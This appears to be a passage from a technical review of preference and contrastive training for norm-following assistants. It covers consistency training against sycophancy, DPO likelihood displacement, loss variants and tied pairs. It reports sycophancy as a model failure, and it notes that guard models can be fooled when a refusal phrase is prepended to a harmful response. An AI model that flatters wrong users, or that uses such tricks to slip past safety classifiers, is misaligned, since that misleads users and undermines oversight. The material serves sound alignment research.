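Contrasting the requests worked much better than demonstrating good answers to the harmless ones, with little or no loss of safety. The contrastive stage used 500 additional harmful requests beyond those in the demonstrations, though without responses to them. Llama 3 8B lost some general ability in this stage, with its accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice science questions falling by five and six points.

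Nobody matched these requests one to one. The loss compared requests across the two groups and gave the most similar ones the most weight, so it partly did the matching. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that, for text classifiers, keeping an item and its edits together helped reliably only when the loss compared them. A developer with many unmatched examples of both kinds might therefore try a contrastive loss before paying for careful pairs. Training on reasons without stock refusals is also inexpensive, and it helped at every size Kim and Kim tried, from 256 to 2,048 safety examples.

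### Facts that should not change the action

After the learner in the consent example has seen both records, eight rules remain. All require missing consent, but seven add other conditions, such as "withhold the file if consent is missing and the recipient is a broker." To exclude those seven, the developer has to change facts that don't matter and show that the action stays the same. For example, if the record says "no" and an accountant asks for a different customer's file to go to a bank, the assistant should still withhold it. This one example excludes all seven. Although a decisive fact has to be changed by itself, the developer can change many irrelevant facts at once because the unchanged action shows that none of them was necessary.

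In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They copy a plain multiple-choice question and add a statement that the user likes one of the wrong answers. The model answers the plain question, and SFT then trains it to give the same response to the copy. Nobody has to write a demonstration, because the model can already respond properly when the user's preference is absent.

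They also tested a version that works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Before training models this way, they recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on the plain question and substituted them while the model read the copy with the user's opinion. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. With substitution at only one layer, the figure was 65%. This showed how much the model could gain by processing both prompts alike, so they trained models to do so without the substitution. The training reduced sycophancy about as well as training on the responses.

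Both methods made every model tested less sycophantic, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. Accuracy rose slightly for two of the larger Gemma models. SFT on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, gave worse results overall for every model, though it tied on sycophancy for the smallest. Demonstrations from the model being trained don't pull it toward another model's mistakes.

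Irpan and colleagues also trained with DPO, which allows a direct comparison between demonstrations and action pairs. They used the response to the plain question as the preferred response and the response to the copy as the rejected one. The preferred responses came from the same source as in SFT, so the two methods differed mainly in the added rejected responses and the loss. DPO was extremely effective for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but was the worst of the methods for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One possible reason is that a model that seldom gives in to the user often produces two equally good responses, so DPO trains on differences that don't matter. A developer could avoid this by keeping only the pairs in which the user's opinion changed the answer.

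Consistency training can't correct a model that is wrong to begin with. If the assistant sends Mr. Ruiz's file in 70% of its responses to Dana's plain request, this training would teach it to do the same when she adds that her manager is waiting. The developer first has to teach the consent rule or keep only the responses that follow it.

Someone also has to decide which additions are irrelevant. "I'm sure he won't mind" should change nothing, while "he emailed us his consent this morning" may change the right action if the email is in the customer records. An assistant that learned to ignore everything Dana adds would miss the email.

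### When something else separates the two groups

Training on two contrasting groups of examples encourages the model to learn whatever distinguishes them, which may not be the fact the developer had in mind. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that even when examples of bad behavior have little effect by themselves, adding good examples that lack a particular feature of the bad ones can teach the model to behave badly whenever that feature is present.

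Guard models, which label other models' responses as harmful or harmless, have learned a wrong cue of this kind. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful response can make a guard model label it harmless. In one training set for such models, no response to a harmful request both contained a refusal and was harmful, so none of those responses contradicted the shortcut.

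The political pairs may have a similar weakness. In both examples that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless half is a question, such as what role an agency played in a refugee policy, and the harmful half is an instruction to argue for something. A model could do well on such pairs by answering questions and refusing instructions. The test pairs came from the same generator, so they might not reveal this. Testing the model on instructions to write something neutral and on questions that ask for propaganda would show whether it had learned the intended distinction.

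Even carefully written pairs of situations about consent may teach the assistant to read only the consent field. A small set of related situations can prevent this and the other mistakes described above.

| Situation | Right action | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The field says "no." | Withhold | Sending every file |
| The field says "yes." | Send | Withholding every file |
| The field says "no," and the sender, customer and recipient are all different. | Withhold | Applying the rule only to brokers or to Mr. Ruiz |
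| The field says "no," and Dana is sure he won't mind. | Withhold | Deferring to the employee's opinion |
| The field says "yes," but the customer withdrew his consent by email last week. | Withhold | Reading only the field |
| The field says "no," but the customer has since consented by email. | Send | Reading only the field, or ignoring everything else |

The last two rows break the link between the word in the field and the right action. If they are rare in the training data, the assistant can still be right most of the time by reading only the field, so the developer has to include enough of them to make that unreliable. That may not take many, since a small share of deciding demonstrations had a large effect in the trading-voyage experiment.

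## Choosing a loss for closely matched pairs

Writing the two replies of an action pair in nearly the same words removes differences that don't matter. It also makes the pair harder to train on, because DPO adjusts token probabilities and most tokens of the acceptable reply also appear in the unacceptable one.

### What DPO does to each token

Suppose Mr. Ruiz has not consented, and the developer pairs "I won't send the file" with "I will send the file." For simplicity, treat each word as one token. One DPO step moves the model's parameters in the direction

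$$\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})\;-\;\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

The first sum pushes up the probability of every token in the acceptable reply, and the second pushes down the probability of every token in the unacceptable one. As *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, $\beta$ scales all of these pushes equally, whether or not a token bears on the preference.

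*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works out which parts of the DPO gradient remain when the two responses are almost identical. For example, the preferred reply might be "I won't send the file" and the rejected one "I will send the file." The word "I" follows the same text in both replies, so its two gradient terms are equal and cancel. At the next word, DPO raises the probability of "won't" and lowers that of "will." Both replies then contain "send the file," but the phrase follows different words in each, so its gradients differ and don't cancel.

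In a small example, a model follows "I" with "won't" 95% of the time and "will" 5% of the time. It then chooses between "send" and "withhold," picking "send" 80% of the time after "I won't" and 40% of the time after "I will," and always ends with "the file." Because the two contexts are so similar, we assume that training changes the score of "send" by the same amount in both.

Raising a word's score increases its log-probability at a rate of one minus its probability. The acceptable reply therefore pushes the score of "send" up with a strength of 0.2, but the unacceptable reply pushes it down with a strength of 0.6, so the net push is downward. The table shows the effect of one deliberately large step, which changes the scores of "won't" and "will" by 0.5 and those of "send" and "withhold" by 0.2.

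| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't send the file" (acceptable half of the pair) | 76.0% | 71.5% |
| "I will send the file" (unacceptable half) | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| "I won't withhold the file" | 19.0% | 26.6% |
| "I will withhold the file" | 3.0% | 1.3% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.12 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64, which looks like progress in the training log. But "I won't withhold the file" is a promise to send it, and the assistant now agrees to send the file 27% of the time, up from 21%.

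Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version for responses that differ in one token. They assume that the shared words after the difference are more likely in the preferred response, as "send" is here. To a first approximation, the opening then stays the same, the differing token gains, and every shared token after it loses. (If the shared words were less likely in the preferred response, the same arithmetic would raise them in both.)

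They checked this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative," the probability of the correct response rose. When both continued with "sentiment," it fell, and it fell further with "sentiment based on my judgement." A developer can probably reduce the problem without changing the loss by putting the words that differ near the end of both responses.

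### When a third response gains

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the loss goes down but the preferred responses become less likely. This is harmless if the responses that become more likely instead are just as good, but they call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse, such as the opposite answer. The basic observation is well established. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works for DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both responses toward zero.

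Razin and colleagues produced the effect with single-token responses, which have no shared ending that could cause it. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement and ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never," the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes," the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

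Their explanation starts from how a model scores the next token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and multiplies this by another list, $W_z$, that belongs to the candidate token $z$. DPO moves $h$ along $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. Apart from a term that is the same for every token, the log-probability of any third token then changes in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big)$$

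"No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so subtracting one token's vector from the other's removes much of what they have in common. The remaining direction can point toward "Yes." Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token becomes more likely in the single-token case, but they hold the hidden embeddings fixed, while Razin and colleagues let them change.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

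$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups.

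Similar wording was an earlier explanation for displacement. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed in 2024 that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses when the edit distance is small, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. But when Razin and colleagues ranked the same UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the ranking did not predict displacement. Minimal pairs could still cause displacement, since UltraFeedback's responses come from different models and probably include few pairs as close as a deliberately edited one. The result does show that edit distance is a poor way to find the harmful pairs in an ordinary dataset. *DCRM* (2025) even proposes that the best pairs combine a large gap in quality with a small difference in wording and probability.

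### The refusal experiment

Displacement matters most for norms because the probability can move to responses that violate them. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and had a judge label each as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as the preferred responses, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were refusals or neither was. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

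Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on new requests. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual tradeoff between safety and usefulness does not explain the drops.

The models already refused most of the requests, and in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, much like pairing "No" with "Never." These aren't proper action pairs, but using only proper ones may not be enough protection, because a model can also represent "I won't send the file" and "I will send the file" very similarly.

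### What later work adds

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute the problem to similarity between the paired responses but measure that similarity in different ways. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) argue that none of the existing explanations covers both DPO and losses that have no reference policy. They attribute the problem instead to the cancellation of the term $Z(x)$ in DPO's derivation. Without $Z(x)$, the loss does not constrain the total probability of the two responses, so some of that probability can shift to responses that never appear in the data.

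They also found that after DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that lost most in each response had typically fallen by about 10. A drop of that size in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if every other token stays the same. This helps explain why a model can write better answers while the preferred responses in its training data become less likely. The model may have stopped using one particular word while still giving the same kind of answer.

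### Adding supervised training on the acceptable reply

The most common remedy is to add an SFT term for the preferred response. Yuan and colleagues' analysis shows why this works and where it can go wrong. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small step,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\propto a\lVert g_w\rVert^2-b\,g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\propto a\,g_w\cdot g_l-b\lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

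The weight $a$ sets how strongly the loss pushes the preferred response up, and $b$ sets how strongly it pushes the rejected one down. The two are equal in DPO, and adding an SFT term increases only $a$. Suppose the two responses are similar, with $\lVert g_w\rVert^2=1$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2=1.44$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=1.1$, and $b$ stays at 1.

| Loss | $a$ | Change for the acceptable reply | Change for the unacceptable reply |
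|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| DPO with a small SFT term | 1.2 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| DPO with a larger SFT term | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The small SFT term gives the desired result. The larger one makes the violation more likely too, because the two replies share most of their words. In this example $a$ has to lie between 1.10 and about 1.31, and this range narrows as the gradients become more similar. DPO's weights shrink as the margin grows, while a fixed SFT term keeps its strength, so a setting that works early in training can be too strong later.

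In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. But DPO raised refusal rates more when Razin and colleagues instead filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data and no training.

The filter worked largely by removing pairs of two refusals or two violations. A developer can also find these pairs by checking each reply against the norm, and that check should come first. Filtering deliberately matched pairs by CHES afterward might remove the pairs that isolate the norm.

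### Acting only when the acceptable reply loses

Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(u_\theta(x,y_w)-u_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the preferred response has gained probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, DPO-Positive and three losses that always include an SFT term all raised the probability of preferred responses, while DPO lowered it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025), however, argues that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability is already close to zero, and that rejected responses still dominate the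 training.

Fodeh and colleagues compared such losses on nearly identical pairs, using models that extract information from text into structured records. Most rejected outputs are copies of the correct one with a single mistake, such as a wrong label or a missing record. Only 13% to 20% of the tokens in a correct output affect whether it is right, and the rest are mostly brackets, field names and other formatting.

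Their own method, TAB-PO, adds an SFT term only for tokens in the correct output that the model gives a probability below 87%. The table shows the change in F1 score (on a 0 to 100 scale) relative to the model after SFT, averaged over six models. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

| Loss | Labels in clinical messages | Relations in scientific texts |
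|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| IPO | −42.3 | 0.6 |
| TAB-PO | 4.5 | 7.9 |

DPO hardly improved on SFT on these pairs, and DPO-Positive was only slightly better. IPO collapsed so severely on one task that unsuitable settings may be the cause. TAB-PO's gains seem to come mostly from its SFT term. When the researchers applied that term only to tokens with a probability below 25%, scores on the clinical task fell by an average of 18 points. None of the rival losses added an SFT term for every token, so the comparison doesn't show whether the term needed to be limited to selected tokens.

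### Giving shared words less weight

Another approach is to reduce the influence of the words that the two replies share. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TD-DPO* with models that talk with autistic children in therapy exercises. The norm was that the models should not go along with a child's wrong or evasive answer. GPT-4.1 created 912 pairs by making small edits to the models' replies.

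Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B avoided going along with the child in 58% of test cases. DPO raised this to 87%, but replies of 30 tokens or more also rose from 2% to 10%, and repetition quadrupled. The model had become less likely to produce the marker that ends a reply. This fits the token-level account, because both replies in a pair contain the end marker, and it always comes after the point where they differ.

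TD-DPO doubles the weight of the differing tokens in the rejected reply and halves the weight of the shared ones. It raised the success rate to 92%, and fewer than 1% of replies reached 30 tokens. Reducing the weight of shared tokens almost to zero made results worse, so keeping some weight on them helps.

The close matching itself helped a little. When Lai and colleagues left out the instruction to make minimal edits, success fell from 87% to 84% with DPO and from 92% to 88% with TD-DPO. With 182 test cases, these differences amount to five and eight cases.

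Im and colleagues leave the tokens alone and penalize changes in the pair's total probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars mark probabilities adjusted for the response's length. In the example with "won't" and "will," the pair's total fell from 78% to 72%, and this penalty would push it back up. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding the penalty improved AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% and general benchmark scores by more than 9%, relative to scores without it. Those results come from ordinary preference data, not from minimal pairs.

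### Anchored losses and the strength of the push

Anchored losses, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced alongside their revised pairs, judge each response against the reference policy separately. APO-zero is

$$-\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero pushes hardest on a response when its implicit reward is 0, and the push weakens as the reward moves away from 0 in either direction. Both rewards start at 0, so the first step points the same way as DPO's and can cause the same displacement. The two methods differ later in training. If the acceptable reply's reward is −0.5 and the unacceptable one's is −3, APO-zero pushes the first up about five times as hard as it pushes the second down. This helps the acceptable reply recover, though a very similar unacceptable reply will partly recover with it. If the acceptable reply has already fallen to −5,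 the push on it is less than 3% of its original strength, whereas DPO-Positive's penalty keeps growing as the reward falls.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that APO-zero beat DPO on their minimally revised pairs. They also propose APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more. It suits data in which even the preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes.

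DPO's weight on a pair, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, shrinks during training. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps this weight near a target by lowering $\beta$ when the average margin gets too large and raising it when the margin is too small. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate from 19.2% to 22.7%, while the best fixed schedule for changing $\beta$ reached 20.3%. The paper did not test closely matched pairs, where the method might make displacement worse because it keeps training on pairs that would by then have little weight under DPO.

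Pang and colleagues use DPO on clear pairs, then SFT on unclear ones. Their method is meant for replies of nearly equal quality, such as two refusals where one is slightly better, and not for minimal pairs.

### Losses that need no pairs

KTO scores acceptable and unacceptable replies one at a time, so it doesn't require a match. It is a close relative of APO-zero. If KTO's baseline $z$ is 0, its losses for the two replies of a pair add up to

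$$1-\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is APO-zero plus 1. A developer could therefore train with either loss after splitting the pairs. Splitting has three costs, which matter more the closer the match was.

First, the pushes on the shared opening no longer cancel within each example. If 500 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable replies all begin with "I," the net push is against "I." KTO weights each label separately, and doubling the weight of the acceptable replies restores the balance at the start of training. Even then, the pushes cancel only on average, and a small dataset may leave a lot of noise.

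Second, KTO's loss can't detect when the two replies in a pair have failed to separate. Suppose both replies have risen to an implicit reward of 2, as can happen when they share most of their words. DPO still gives the pair its full initial weight of 0.5 because the margin is 0. With a baseline of 0, KTO's weight on each reply has fallen to about 40% of its initial value. This would be corrected if the baseline had also risen to 2, but the baseline reflects the model's overall drift rather than that of one pair.

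Third, the effect of training on each half of a pair becomes harder to predict. Yuan and colleagues find that under KTO, the direction of this effect depends on the weights the developer chooses for the two labels.

With ordinary chat data, these drawbacks seem small. Splitting pairs did no detectable harm in the KTO experiment on Mistral. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, which used intact pairs, KTO scored 16.9% against DPO's 19.2% for Llama 3 8B, and the two tied at 17.2% for Qwen3 8B. None of these experiments used minimal pairs. KTO is most useful when the data isn't paired, or when one label is much more common than the other. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) notes that in most preference datasets rejected responses far outnumber preferred ones.

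### What to log

The margin and the share of pairs that the model orders correctly can both improve during catastrophic displacement. A developer should therefore log the average log-probability of acceptable and of unacceptable replies separately, on pairs held out of training, along with the length of sampled replies. A fall in the average for acceptable replies doesn't prove harm, because the probability may have moved to equally good replies. To find out, the developer has to sample replies regularly and count how many break the norm.

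| Data | Suitable loss | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Action pairs in clearly different words | DPO | Acceptable replies keep losing probability, and more sampled replies break the norm. |
| Nearly identical action pairs | DPO with a small SFT term, or with less weight on shared tokens | Acceptable replies lose probability (too little SFT), unacceptable ones gain it (too much), or sampled replies become long and repetitive. |
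| Pairs in which both replies follow the norm and one is better | SFT on the better reply | If these pairs stay in the DPO data, the margin grows while violations increase. |
| Pairs whose acceptable reply is worse than the model's own | APO-down, or DPO after rewriting the reply | Acceptable replies gain probability while sampled replies get worse. |
| Acceptable and unacceptable replies to different requests | KTO, with weights that balance the two labels | Both kinds of reply gain probability, or both lose it. |

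## Removing spurious correlations with tied pairs

Careful editing and a suitable loss can't remove a difference nobody noticed, and ordinary preference data contain many such differences. Two of the best known are length and agreement with the user. People who compare answers often choose the longer one regardless of its quality, and they favor answers that agree with what they already believe, so the trained models become wordy and sycophantic. Moya and colleagues work out how much weight DPO gives to spurious features like these, and show that adding tied pairs reduces that weight.

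### Where the unwanted weight comes from

They use the log-linear model introduced earlier, whose weights $v$ start at zero. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good a reply is, and the rest are spurious. Suppose the only causal feature is how well a reply follows the consent rule, and the only spurious feature is its length. For each preference pair, $\delta_c$ is the preferred reply's score for following the rule minus the rejected reply's, and $\delta_s$ is the corresponding difference in length.

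Averaged over all pairs, DPO pushes the weights along $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-\beta\,v\cdot\delta)\,\delta]$. While margins are small, $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac{z}{4}$ (for margins up to 1, the error is below 0.02). With this approximation, the average push becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,M v,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\delta],\quad M=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}]$$

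The first term is a constant push toward whatever the preferred replies have more of. The second is a resistance that grows with the weights. $M$ contains the second moments $M_{cc}$ and $M_{ss}$, which are the averages of $\delta_c^2$ and $\delta_s^2$, and the cross-moment $M_{cs}$, which is the average of $\delta_c\delta_s$. Training settles where the two terms balance, at $Mv=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu$. For two features, the solution is

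$$v_c=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{M_{ss}\,\mu_c-M_{cs}\,\mu_s}{M_{cc}M_{ss}-M_{cs}^2},\qquad v_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{M_{cc}\,\mu_s-M_{cs}\,\mu_c}{M_{cc}M_{ss}-M_{cs}^2}$$

Length can gain weight in two ways, both of which appear in the numerator of $v_s$. Preferred replies can be longer on average (the mean difference $\mu_s$), or length can be correlated with the causal feature ($M_{cs}$). As an example, let the mean differences be 0.08 for the rule and 0.06 for length, both second moments 1, and the cross-moment 0.5. These values represent very noisy preferences, chosen so that the approximation holds. The table gives the resulting weights in units of $2/\beta$, and then the weights when only one of the two is present.

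| Preference data | Weight on the rule | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| Mean difference only ($M_{cs}=0$) | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| Correlation only ($\mu_s=0$) | 0.107 | −0.053 |

In the last row, longer replies tend to follow the rule better, but preferred replies are no longer than rejected ones, so the model learns a negative weight on length. In the first row, the two routes partly cancel.

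Moya and colleagues prove that if either route is open, the spurious weight is nonzero for almost all values of the averages, but the exceptions are important. In the example, $v_s$ is zero when $\mu_s$ is 0.04, which is the mean difference we would expect if annotators cared only about the rule and length was merely correlated with it. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only by features that the model measures exactly, the exact DPO optimum gives length no weight, however strong the correlation. The other 0.02 therefore needs another explanation. Annotators may like long replies for their own sake, or the model may measure compliance imperfectly, so that length helps predict the part it misses. Kaushik and colleagues gave the second explanation for why classifiers of film reviews rely on genre.

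Both conditions are common in practice. Stopping training early can also leave some weight on length, because the first training step moves the weights along $\mu$, so any mean difference in length affects them immediately. When Moya and colleagues simulated annotators who considered only causal features, the spurious weights overshot early in training and then gradually fell.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

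The weights depend on the data only through the averages $\mu$ and $M$. With ten times as many pairs from the same source, we would estimate these averages, and therefore the same unwanted weight, more precisely.

Relying on length does no harm as long as length keeps its relation to quality. If the relation changes, the average log-likelihood of the correct preferences changes by about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,v_s\,\big(\mu_s^{\text{new}}-\mu_s^{\text{old}}\big)$$

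Suppose the better replies in the example become the shorter ones, so that $\mu_s$ goes from 0.06 to −0.06. The average margin then falls from 0.0139 to 0.0075. Moya and colleagues split a model's total shortfall in new conditions into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift error, which doesn't.

They looked for the same pattern in a small neural network trained on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs. One spurious feature tracked quality with much less noise than the causal features did, so training favored using it. On test pairs where the correlation was reversed, accuracy stayed near 25% at every training set size. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only with the larger training sets. In the smaller ones, estimation error hid most of the benefit.

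### What tied pairs change

To use a tied pair, a developer picks one of its two replies at random, labels it the winner and adds the pair to the ordinary DPO data. This does more than add noise because DPO updates the model more strongly on pairs that it gets wrong.

Suppose a long reply has a margin of 1 over a short reply of equal quality. If the long reply is labeled the winner, DPO increases the weight on length with a strength of $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. If the short reply is labeled the winner, DPO reduces that weight with a strength of $\sigma(1)=0.73$. With random labels, the average push is therefore 0.23 against length. At a margin of 0, both strengths are 0.5, so the average push is 0. Both replies follow the rule equally well, so neither label changes the weight on the rule.

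In the formula, ties don't change $\mu_s$ or $M_{cs}$, but they increase $M_{ss}$, the resistance to a weight on length. Suppose the developer adds as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, and the two responses in each tie differ in length by about 1.7 times the typical amount. This adds 3 to the second moment of length. The next table compares this with adding the same number of perfect minimal pairs, which have equal lengths and the same noisy preferences about the rule.

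| Added to the original pairs | Weight on the rule | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| Minimal pairs | 0.074 | 0.023 |
| Tied pairs | 0.077 | 0.005 |

Ties also bring the weight on the rule closer to 0.08, its value when length plays no part. The average margin falls slightly on familiar data, from 0.0139 to 0.0130, but rises from 0.0075 to 0.0117 on data where the relation reverses.

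A perfect minimal pair has $\delta_s=0$, so it does not push the length weight up or down. If all the data consist of such pairs, the weight stays at zero. If the data also contain ordinary pairs, minimal pairs do little to reduce the length weight learned from the ordinary ones. In this example, the weight would never fall below 0.02, no matter how many minimal pairs the developer added.

Moya and colleagues give a general bound for ties. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, $\lambda_0$ the second moment of each spurious feature in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ its second moment in the ties. Ties then shrink the overall spurious weight to at most

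$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size. In the example this is 25%, and the actual figure is 20%. The bound assumes that the spurious features are uncorrelated and vary equally. It also assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen the push toward spurious features through their correlations with causal ones.

Neither ties nor minimal pairs correct a habit the model had before preference training. Suppose the reference policy gives the longer of two equally good replies three times as often as the shorter one. DPO's margin measures change from the reference policy, so a tie's loss is lowest when the ratio is still three to one. RLHF has the same limitation, because if the reward model scores two replies equally, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy preserves their ratio. A developer could correct the habit earlier by balancing the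 SFT demonstrations, or could train on pairs in which the shorter reply wins. However, the loss on such pairs keeps falling as the preference for the shorter reply grows, and too many of them may make the assistant curt.

Ties are also worryingly similar to the data in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where most pairs consisted of two refusals and DPO made the models refuse less. But those pairs had a fixed winner. If a developer includes each tie twice, once in each order, the two gradients cancel exactly at the start of training, so they don't push probability toward a third reply. If each tie appears only once, with a random label, the gradients cancel only on average, and a large model may memorize the individual labels. Including both orders, ideally in the same batch, is therefore safer.

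### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model by having Llama 3.2 1B choose between two hotels for a traveler. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the street number, had no effect on quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the 5,000 training pairs.

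The researchers then added ties, which made up 30% of the enlarged training set. Each tie was a pair of hotels of nearly equal quality with a random label. In "high-contrast" ties, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In "low-contrast" ties, these details followed quality as usual, so they differed little between the two hotels. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on test pairs where the irrelevant details tracked quality as before, had no relation to it, or had the opposite relation.

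| Training data | As before | No relation | Opposite relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| High-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The models trained with ties had more training data, but this can't explain the 10-point gap between the two kinds of tie, because the training sets for both kinds were the same size. In a separate series with five runs per setting, accuracy under the opposite relation was 64.1% with no ties. It rose by 11.4 points when ties made up only a tenth of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

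The last row doesn't quite fit the theory. A model that ignored the irrelevant details would do equally well on all three tests, and one that still gave them positive weight would do worst under the opposite relation. This model did worst when the details were random. It may use them in a way that a single weight can't describe, for example by becoming less reliable when an old building has a huge lobby.

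### Choosing which ties to use

Ties differ in value. If the model is already indifferent between the two replies, the tie has nothing to correct. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate how much each tie would reduce a log-linear model's reliance on spurious features. Let $d$ be the difference between the two replies' spurious features and $m$ the margin between them. The average gradient from the two possible labels is

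$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

The benefit depends on the size of this push and on whether it points against the model's current reliance on spurious features. Computing the direction takes a lot of work and requires knowing the spurious features or being able to estimate their effect. The margin $m$ is easy to compute because it only requires running the trained model and the reference policy on both replies. If the differences in the ties follow a bell curve with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.2.

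This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Measure its margin on each candidate tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest margins, whichever reply they favor.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the chosen ties.

The researchers tested this with Llama 3.2 1B on a new version of the hotel task and on requests from a public safety dataset. In the safety task, the safe response was always preferred. They inserted blue diamond emojis into both responses, usually more into the safe one. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy without emojis. At test time, they reversed the correlations.

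Accuracy on hotels was 92.1% with 500 chosen ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On the emoji task it was 68.4% and 59.3%. In both tasks, the 500 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones, and on hotels 300 chosen ties did too. A more elaborate method that estimates the direction of the push as well as its size did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. Choosing ties can give no advantage if the developer trains on every candidate.

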